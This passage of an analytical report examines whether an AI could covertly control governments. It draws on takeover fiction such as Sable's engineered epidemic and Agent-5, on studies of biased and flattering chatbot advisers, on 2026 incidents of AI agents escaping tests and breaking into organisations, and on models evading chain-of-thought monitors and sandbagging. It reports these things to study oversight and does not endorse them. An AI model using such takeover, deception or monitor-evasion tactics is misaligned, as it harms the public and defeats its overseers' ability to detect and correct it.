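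According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copies of the AI Sable begin to coordinate after Galvanic sells it to other companies. Sable steals its own files, obtains 2,000 chips by theft, fraud or blackmail, and secretly replaces Sable-mini, the public version, with one of its own design. It earns money as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video in job interviews. It also influences lobbyists and sabotages rival companies by spoiling their training runs and creating scandals.

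Sable gains its real hold over governments through an epidemic. It designs a virus that seems to escape from a laboratory by accident, feels like a mild cold and causes 12 kinds of cancer about a month later. Only Sable-mini can design the treatments, and each patient's takes an hour, so the world gives it every available AI chip. Within six months a tenth of the population is dead, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to robots. Sable can decide whom to save, and officials could know exactly how much they depend on Sable-mini and still have no choice but to use it.

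This period lasts for years because Sable has an alignment problem of its own. Training a smarter version of itself might change its goals, so it waits until it understands how it works, which takes three years. Agent-4 solves the same problem in about two months. During those three years, Sable needs people to keep the power on. Afterwards it quickly becomes superintelligent and no longer needs them.

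Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible route. They predict only the ending, and compare it to playing a chess program, which anyone can expect to win without being able to foresee its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, while humans start with all the factories, power stations and weapons. The stories are largely about how an AI might overcome that disadvantage, so their details matter more than the comparison suggests.

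AI in Context rewrote Sable to think in words, run as many separate copies and retrain itself directly, like a more capable version of current models. The plot still worked, so the details it changed matter less than they seem to.

### What all four stories need

Each ruler needs a lead over its rivals, monitoring that fails, and leaders who feel unable to wait.

| Ruler | Lead | How monitoring fails | Why leaders hurry |
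|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 | Two to three months over China | A much weaker AI does most of it | China is close behind |
| The chief executive | Three to six months over American rivals | He switches it off | China, and fear of government control |
| Agent-4 with competitors | One month, soon lost | Experts can't tell which AI is lying | Fear of falling behind America |
| Sable | No equal | Its thoughts change form | Commercial pressure, then the epidemic |

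The lead has to be long enough that no rival AI can expose the leader, but short enough that people are afraid to pause. Both are possible if progress is very fast. When a week brings a year's worth of progress, a two-month lead equals several years of ordinary research. If progress were much slower, companies two months apart would have nearly equal AIs that could check each other. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they chose a single leader partly because they think it is realistic.

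Somebody raises the alarm in every story except Sable's, though better detectors would still help with monitoring. The people in charge then want proof strong enough to justify an expensive stop, but they have funded very little monitoring that could supply it. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing on a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing as Agent-4, it can check only a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

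The hurry is the part people could most easily change. In the race ending, China's leader is frightened enough by November 2027 to offer unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while he is winning, and he rejects the offer.

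## Would officials let an AI adviser decide for them?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 runs the American government only because officials keep taking its advice. Real officials could use an AI without depending on it, and could also depend on it without being steered by it. A minister uses an AI when she has it summarise a report. She depends on it when she no longer checks its output or could no longer do her job without it. It steers her when her decisions shift towards the goals of the AI or of whoever controls it.

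Licences, surveys and chat logs can show whether officials use an AI adviser. Researchers could test whether officials depend on it by switching it off for a week to see whether work stops, or by slipping a mistake into its advice to see whether anyone catches it. Steering by the AI is the hardest to detect because a single decision rarely reveals it. If an adviser recommends building a road through a certain town, that may be the best route. Researchers would have to give similar officials different advisers and check whether their decisions differed in a consistent direction.

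### Who already uses one?

Public employees started using chatbots before most of them had rules for it. Jonathan Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 British professionals in fields such as health, education and social work. Their results, published in 2024, showed that 22% used generative AI at work and 45% knew of its use in their field. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes this use as widespread but disorganised, with little guidance.

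Governments have since bought AI assistants in bulk. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. In 2025 the US House of Representatives offered Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff, and the Pentagon opened a chatbot service to about three million people.

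These figures probably understate use in late 2026. They also count people with access to an AI, not the decisions it influenced. According to the OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, AI already affects how civil servants review evidence, manage people and make decisions.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an AI had any part in a decision. Marsh (2026) begins *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* with the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, many of which he considers nonsensical. People online soon found that several chatbots, when asked for an easy way to set such tariffs, suggested a formula much like the administration's. But the formula mostly divides a trade deficit by imports, and a hurried official could have thought of that without a chatbot.

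Chat logs are better evidence. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

### A second opinion in Stockholm

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, volunteered to the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

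Critics objected quickly. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a security researcher at Karlstad University, warned that people have to be very careful with such tools, iAfrica reports. Kristersson's spokesperson replied that he doesn't give the tools sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

That reply deals with leaks, but the risk of hidden rule depends more on what the AI tells the prime minister than on what he types in. An AI can truthfully answer a question about what other countries have done and still choose which countries to mention. But Kristersson described only using AI, and he can ask a whole civil service the same question.

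### A minister without a ministry

Albania went further, at least formally. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister of state and gave it a role in public procurement. Its avatar, a woman in traditional dress, appeared on two large screens in parliament with a message promising decisions free of favouritism.

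A year later, Diella's role in awarding contracts was still unclear. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency called the project unfinished, and that its staff had only just written the technical specifications. Rama had said he wasn't letting Diella make final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

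Prosecutors have accused managers at the state agency that built and runs Diella of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group. They have charged the agency's director, but the allegations have yet to be proven in court. Nothing so far suggests that anyone misused Diella itself. The main opposition party has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for Diella's decisions, because the government never named a person.

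In Albania, the AI minister Diella holds office while people make the decisions, which reverses the usual story of hidden AI rule. This arrangement could also conceal who is responsible for a decision. Prime Minister Edi Rama calls Albania a nation of cousins, and Diella has no relatives to favour. But if it ever awards contracts, a corrupt official who could set its criteria might steer one to his own cousin while making the choice look impartial.

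### Do officials trust machines too much?

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy deserves. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments that tested for it. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

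In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, because people follow the advice that fits their stereotypes. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

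The civil servants may have been unusually careful. Shortly before the study, a scandal had broken over the Dutch tax authority, which had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to be wary, but these officials learned from a public disaster, which an AI ruling quietly would try to avoid causing.

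In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. Members of the public of similar age and education switched 18% of the time.

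Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate how stubborn people were. They seem to have counted nearly every easy trial with AI advice, including those where the AI only confirmed the person's first answer. People who sensibly kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting the advice.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard that it was still in training. It is reasonable to trust a tested adviser more, and Agent-5 exploits this by faking its test results. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes with a machine that was consistently very accurate, so an adviser with a long record of being right may go unchecked.

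People can catch a machine's mistakes more easily when they can check the answer. The cadets had a guide to the shapes of wings and tails. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* had a much vaguer task, deciding whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Most of a minister's decisions are more like judging those faces than identifying aircraft.

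Having the final say may also make people more willing to rely on a machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, 66% of participants delegated a decision to an algorithm rather than to an equally accurate person. When they could adjust the algorithm's recommendation, the share who chose it rose by 7 percentage points. They also followed advice from an algorithm more closely than almost identical advice from a person, which conflicts with the Dutch results. An official with nominal authority might likewise feel safe relying on an AI because she can always overrule it.

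Many people hardly change what an AI writes for them, even about their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults were told to edit AI-written statements of their political views until the statements were right. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small, though some of the statements may have needed no editing. Officials, too, approve a lot of text that somebody else has drafted.

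Experiments this short can't show whether officials would eventually be unable to work without an AI, but staffing gives some indication. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, an AI system for finding targets, with only 20 people and performed about as well as a unit in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the army moves the people it no longer needs for targeting to different jobs, it can't quickly go back to the old method.

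### A mayor with a biased chatbot

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied something close to Agent-5's relationship with officials. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being a mayor with leftover money to divide among four services. Each person proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

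The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the money available, when the chatbot leaned towards the other party.

| Participants | Chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans | Liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. If the mayor had $100 million, the Democrats would have taken $8.4 million from education and welfare. Participants sent only about five messages on average. Nearly half asked the chatbot for its opinion, so it often didn't have to volunteer one.

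Of the people with a biased chatbot, 54% noticed the bias, but noticing didn't seem to protect them. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between those who noticed and those who didn't, although their sample was too small to rule one out. The chatbots used similar persuasion techniques whatever their politics, but differed in what they emphasised, such as safety or fairness. This selective emphasis resembles GW's plan in *Metal Gear Solid 2* to create context.

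An AI adviser would probably sway a real mayor less, because she has a finance department, a council and some idea of what happened to last year's budget, all of which the participants lacked. Fisher and colleagues also measured the effect only immediately after the discussion, and the persuasion experiments suggest that it would fade. But a budget takes only one decision, which would stand even if the mayor later returned to her earlier opinion.

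An AI can also shift people's views while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favoured one side moved towards that side in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which many people already have opinions. Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased. Scientific American reports that warning people before or after they wrote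 didn't reduce the shift.

### Does flattery steer people?

Agent-5 often tells officials what they want to hear. If it did only that, the officials would be steering the AI. This kind of steering already happens by accident. AlgorithmWatch, the organisation where Marsh works, tested chatbots with policy questions that named the minister the answer was for. When the minister's name was changed, the chatbots sometimes presented the opposite policy as the one best supported by the evidence.

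Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether flattery affects what people choose in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). The 1,500 participants did tasks such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give a stranger. In each task, participants said which way they were leaning and then made their choice. In some tasks, they talked to a chatbot before choosing.

The chatbot did flatter them, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't used a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, this effect shrank, but people still didn't end up further apart than they would have without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to push people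 apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. In tasks with a right answer, people did slightly better after talking to it. That's reassuring if the adviser is honest. But the experiment also shows that a chatbot can lead people away from their first idea while agreeing with them and complimenting them, and a misaligned AI could do the same.

It's less clear whether flattery makes people come back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering AI more than one that didn't flatter and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary chatbot already flattered people a good deal, as did most of the 54 other models,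 from eight companies, that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. The two results could both be true if people like about as much flattery as they now get.

### What could other people do about it?

Nearly all these experiments put one person alone with one adviser, whereas a government includes other people, some of whom would be glad to find a mistake.

A government normally has many advisers, whose biases differ. In the simulation in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, biased advice from an algorithm changed outcomes more than equally biased human advice did, because the human advice varied. Suppose a hundred offices each have a human adviser who tends to favour military spending. Some will push hard for it, while others will hardly mention it or will sometimes argue against it. If the advisers were instead copies of one AI, they could all push for it every day.

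Buying AIs from rival companies would restore some of the variety. Officials could also ask two of them the same question and record where they disagree, which is roughly how they would test for steering. But rival AIs are more alike than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

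Shared mistakes are a smaller problem when officials compare AIs to detect a secret loyalty than when they compare them for ordinary advice. If one company's chief executive had secretly made its AI loyal to him, his competitors' AIs wouldn't have that loyalty, and their advice should differ on the subjects he cared about. The comparison fails if the AIs make a deal with each other, as Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart do in AI 2027.

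Civil servants remember what went wrong last time, and they can object, delay or talk to a journalist. They are a weaker check if they rely on the same AI as their minister, because it could then write the department's proposal, the treasury's objections and the minister's summary of both.

The Albanian case shows that prosecutors can investigate the people around an AI without understanding how it works. Courts are slower and usually act only after someone complains. The Dutch parents knew the tax authority wanted money back from them, and it still took them years to be believed. Someone who loses a contract because of a slightly biased recommendation may never suspect anything.

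Opposition parties have the strongest motive to expose a minister who does whatever an AI suggests, unless their own leaders consult the same AI. Voters can remove the minister, but the same AI would probably advise the next one.

A biased AI probably couldn't gradually take over a school budget, because the figures are public, several groups want the money, and there will be another budget next year. A government could also change suppliers if it kept enough people who could do the work in the meantime.

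### When there is no time to ask anyone else

Military decisions leave less room for second opinions. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American commanders used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to get information in minutes that once took hours or days. A commander who has to decide in minutes can't easily consult another company's AI, and no court will review the decision first. The United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command systems, partly to act faster. If one speeds up, the others have a reason to do the same, even if they know their systems make mistakes.

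Secrecy makes independent checks harder too. Few outsiders are allowed to see classified advice, journalists can't get it through freedom of information requests, and a government might approve only one or two AIs to handle it.

But speed and secrecy can't explain how an AI would capture a whole government, since most laws take months and people argue about them in public. Speed and secrecy better explain Agent-5's approach, because it gains much of its power by exaggerating a military threat. A false report about Chinese drones could lead to years of slow, public decisions about factories and budgets, all made by people who couldn't check the report.

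The cadets' results suggest that training could help officers question such advice, although the experiment can't show that training caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an army can make its officers' judgement irrelevant if its standing procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy justifies.

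## Could such control stay hidden for years?

Officials are unlikely to check an adviser they have no reason to suspect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom explained why an AI might not arouse suspicion until it was too late to stop it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the passage.

Bostrom's scenario starts with accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster are repeatedly wrong. Researchers then test a far more capable AI in a closed environment. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out.

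The researchers wrongly assume that the trend will continue. An AI whose goals differ from theirs has a reason to cooperate while they can still shut it down, but not afterwards. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour the treacherous turn. Good test results can't rule it out, because an AI that is waiting for its chance would pass the same tests as one that shares its developers' goals. Similarly, in "Evidence", Calvin can't conclude that Byerley is a robot from the fact that he keeps Asimov's Laws, because a very good man would keep them too.

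The AI may not plan any of this from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, developers give an AI the goal of making their project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it realizes that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If people could still stop it, the AI might hide the idea until they no longer could.

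An AI might accept a shutdown if it expected its developers to give the next system similar goals. Bostrom suggests that it could malfunction in a way that led them to a reassuring but false conclusion, so that they would trust its successor more.

In 2016 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that a web of lies quickly becomes very complicated. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, quotes his argument that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them. If he is right, an AI that tried to fake them would probably slip up early, while people could still stop it. But the objection is weaker against an AI that rarely needs to lie, such as the one behind Jivanjee in *River of Gods*.

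### How many people can keep a secret?

Any of the Omegas could give the secret away, a risk that a lone AI doesn't face. The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for this risk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light long ago.

Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the secret is out after t years is

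L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one person doesn't, and the exponential function, exp, turns this yearly risk into the risk over t years.

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is about 4 in a million. With 5,000 people, the risk of exposure is about 2% a year and 18% over ten years. With 50 people, the ten-year risk is 0.2%. By his estimate, a group that wants to keep its risk below 5% can have about 2,500 members if the secret has to last five years, but about 250 if it has to last fifty.

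Replacing people with AI would make such control easier to hide because fewer people could expose it. A secret operation that needed 5,000 people might need only 50 if copies of a loyal AI did the rest of the work. If the copies never revealed the secret, the risk of exposure over ten years would fall by a factor of 90. In Davidson's coup scenarios, AIs could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might otherwise warn everyone else.

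A secret is safest if very few people ever knew it. Replacing people with AIs therefore helps less if those people had to set up the operation first, because they still know what they did and losing their jobs gives them a grievance. Grimes also expects that removing conspirators quickly would make the others panic.

AI copies also don't fit the formula's assumption that people decide independently. People have different consciences, friends and grudges, but copies of one AI have had the same training, so whatever keeps one quiet will probably keep them all quiet. For the same reason, a question that gets one copy to confess might work on thousands.

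### How reliable is the formula?

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. In each case, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards to p. The last two columns of the table apply each estimate to groups of 50 and 5,000 people.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million | Ten-year risk, 50 people | Ten-year risk, 5,000 people |
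|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.2% | 18% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.2% | 19% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 | 11% | 99.9% |

The number of people who knew about PRISM is very uncertain. Grimes counted the NSA's whole staff of 30,000, although he thought that far fewer knew. He chose the higher number to favour the conspirators, because the more people kept the secret, the more reliable each of them must have been. If only 300 knew, p would be a hundred times higher, and a group of 50 would face the 18% risk that the table gives for 5,000.

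Grimes's examples also make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three came to light, and nobody can count the secrets that didn't. Grimes accepts that this could bias his estimate of p but thinks his generous assumptions more than make up for it. That may be true for an ordinary government office, but it is harder to believe for a small group that chose its members for their loyalty.

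Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm before Edward Snowden did. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof, which the rival chief executives in Kastner's scenario lack.

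The original formula also failed when the number of people changed over time. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of Grimes's curves went down, even though the probability that a secret has already leaked can't fall over time. Grimes fixed the mistake in a correction (2016), which left the results for a constant number of people unchanged.

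For very large groups, the result still depends on whether the calculation uses years or weeks. The yearly version allows for at most one expected exposure a year, so even a group of a million would need about three years to reach a 95% risk of exposure. Grimes (2021) used weeks instead in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, and a group of almost 900,000 drug company employees reached that risk in 45 weeks. The choice makes almost no difference for a group of 50, and small groups matter most for hidden rule.

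The formula is useful for comparing a large group with a small one, but the percentages could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It also covers only people who know the secret, so it leaves out outsiders who notice that something is wrong.

### Do AIs leave no trace?

In 2026, AI agents broke out of several tests and acted on the real internet without permission. The table shows how long people took to find out.

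| Who ran the AI | What the AI did | When it acted | Who had noticed, and by when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 7–13 July, after signs from May | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI by 21 July | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it |
| Anthropic | Broke into three real organisations | From April | Anthropic by 30 July | 30 July |
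| UK AI Security Institute | Took forbidden actions online and invented fake people | Before August | The institute by 5 August | By 5 August |

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented case. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, and broke into systems at both companies. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

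METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI's request. They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

If 1,200 people had shared this secret, Grimes's formula would put the chance of one of them exposing it within a week at about 1 in 11,000. The attack came to light within days anyway, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in. On 16 July, the company announced that it suspected an autonomous AI agent, according to a letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own.

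*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials after an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and that was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack.

The agents had been leaving traces for more than two months. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack first appeared in OpenAI's research systems in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concludes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. It had not applied those safeguards to the systems where it kept its least tested models.

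The traces were hard to interpret even afterwards. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million other stored entries, but the copies repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were too confident. Several major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Fortune (August 2026) notes that OpenAI had also asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour went back to May. Outsiders who investigate an AI company may have to rely on that company for the evidence and on its AI to analyse it.

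Anthropic took longer to disclose what had happened in its own tests. According to Anadolu Agency, it announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests that went back to April, about three months earlier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it ran one security test 122 times with seven models. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented people to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. Prometheus also invents people to hide the Omegas, but it does so on their orders.

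In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Real agents broke into servers six months earlier, but they didn't avoid detection for long. This partly supports Goertzel, since the agents were caught before they were good at hiding.

A list of known incidents can't include undetected ones, so it has the same bias as Grimes's three secrets. The agents on this list were also easier to catch than a hidden ruler would be. They were being tested, so their operators had records to search, and most of them broke into something whose owner could complain. An AI that gave a minister slightly slanted advice wouldn't break into anything. It might have front companies to hide, but the owners of such companies can often keep their names out of public records. The incidents are good evidence that AIs can leave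 traces, but weak evidence of how long anyone would take to notice a quieter AI.

### Can developers still read a model's reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can read this text or have another AI search it for signs of deception, whereas police have no such record of a human conspirator's thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

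Reading a model's chain of thought can expose a hidden plan only if the text reveals what the model is doing. In early 2026 this still looked fairly likely. OpenAI had found that models struggled to control their chains of thought, and a model that can't control this text well can't easily keep a plan out of it.

By September this had changed. In its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score for control rose from 16.1% with Sol to 60.9% with Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's more detailed account of the model describes "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

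OpenAI also told Astra to try to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. Bostrom's patient AI would need both skills. But Astra was following instructions. OpenAI also found no sign that it hides reasoning inside ordinary text, so the company thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that don't require much reasoning.

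OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This could well be real progress, but a model that had become better at hiding its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags. The result is therefore less reassuring for a model that is harder to monitor. The researchers in Bostrom's scenario let their AI out because of a similar trend.

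Part of the concern is about Astra's design, a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. A model built this way can do more of its thinking in numbers that people can't read, as Sable does. According to Fortune (September 2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

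By OpenAI's measurements, its models' reasoning is getting harder to read, although this is one company's comparison of two models. OpenAI has responded by monitoring more. It checks full records of what Astra does inside the company, including its chain of thought, and runs monitors whenever a customer's copy uses other software. It also admits that it needs methods that don't rely on reading the chain of thought. One alternative is to watch what an AI does, which is how Hugging Face noticed the attack, but this works better for break-ins than for advice.

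### What if people find out?

A monitor can only give a warning, and somebody then has to act on it. Hagen makes the related point that conspiracies have to stay secret only until the conspirators get what they want. Sometimes they need even less secrecy, because most people either disbelieve a leak or feel unable to act on it.

In response to the attack on Hugging Face, Casar wrote a letter calling for hearings and federal rules, and OpenAI kept many of its research projects paused until they met stricter security requirements. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its report on the attack, while acknowledging that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

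In both endings of *AI 2027*, the public knows about the leaked warning. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain later learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* recounts. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee overrules the warning, but it would have stopped Agent-4 if two members had changed their votes.

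## How much can a story tell us about what is likely?

The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on that vote and many other events. Agent-4 has to acquire its own goals, the safety team has to lack proof, and the committee has to keep the system running. Agent-4 then has to build a successor that serves it, officials have to rely on that successor, China's AI has to cooperate, both governments have to give the AIs factories, and people have to find out too late. Suppose each of these eight steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%.

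The 80% is only an illustration, and success at one step may make later steps more likely. An AI that can fool its monitors can probably also win over a minister. If the first step had an 80% chance and each of the other seven had 95%, the whole story would have a 56% chance. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses an argument in which four safeguards must all fail before AI destroys humanity. There, too, each probability has to be the chance that a safeguard fails given that the previous ones have failed.

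However the steps are related, adding another one can't make a story more probable. But it can make the story more convincing.

### Why detail convinces people

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. In another version, 60 students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, and 56% picked the second.

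Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how well each statement fitted Linda, and feminism fits her better than banking does.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world politics. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the question about suspension alone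 as "suspension without an invasion".

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect would be if the cause happened, and that this higher number then influences their estimate of the chance that both happen.

Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did, although he could have had other reasons to kill someone. Stories about hidden rule nearly always include a motive. For example, Calvin explains why the Machines keep quiet, and Kokotajlo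 and colleagues explain why Agent-5 waits.

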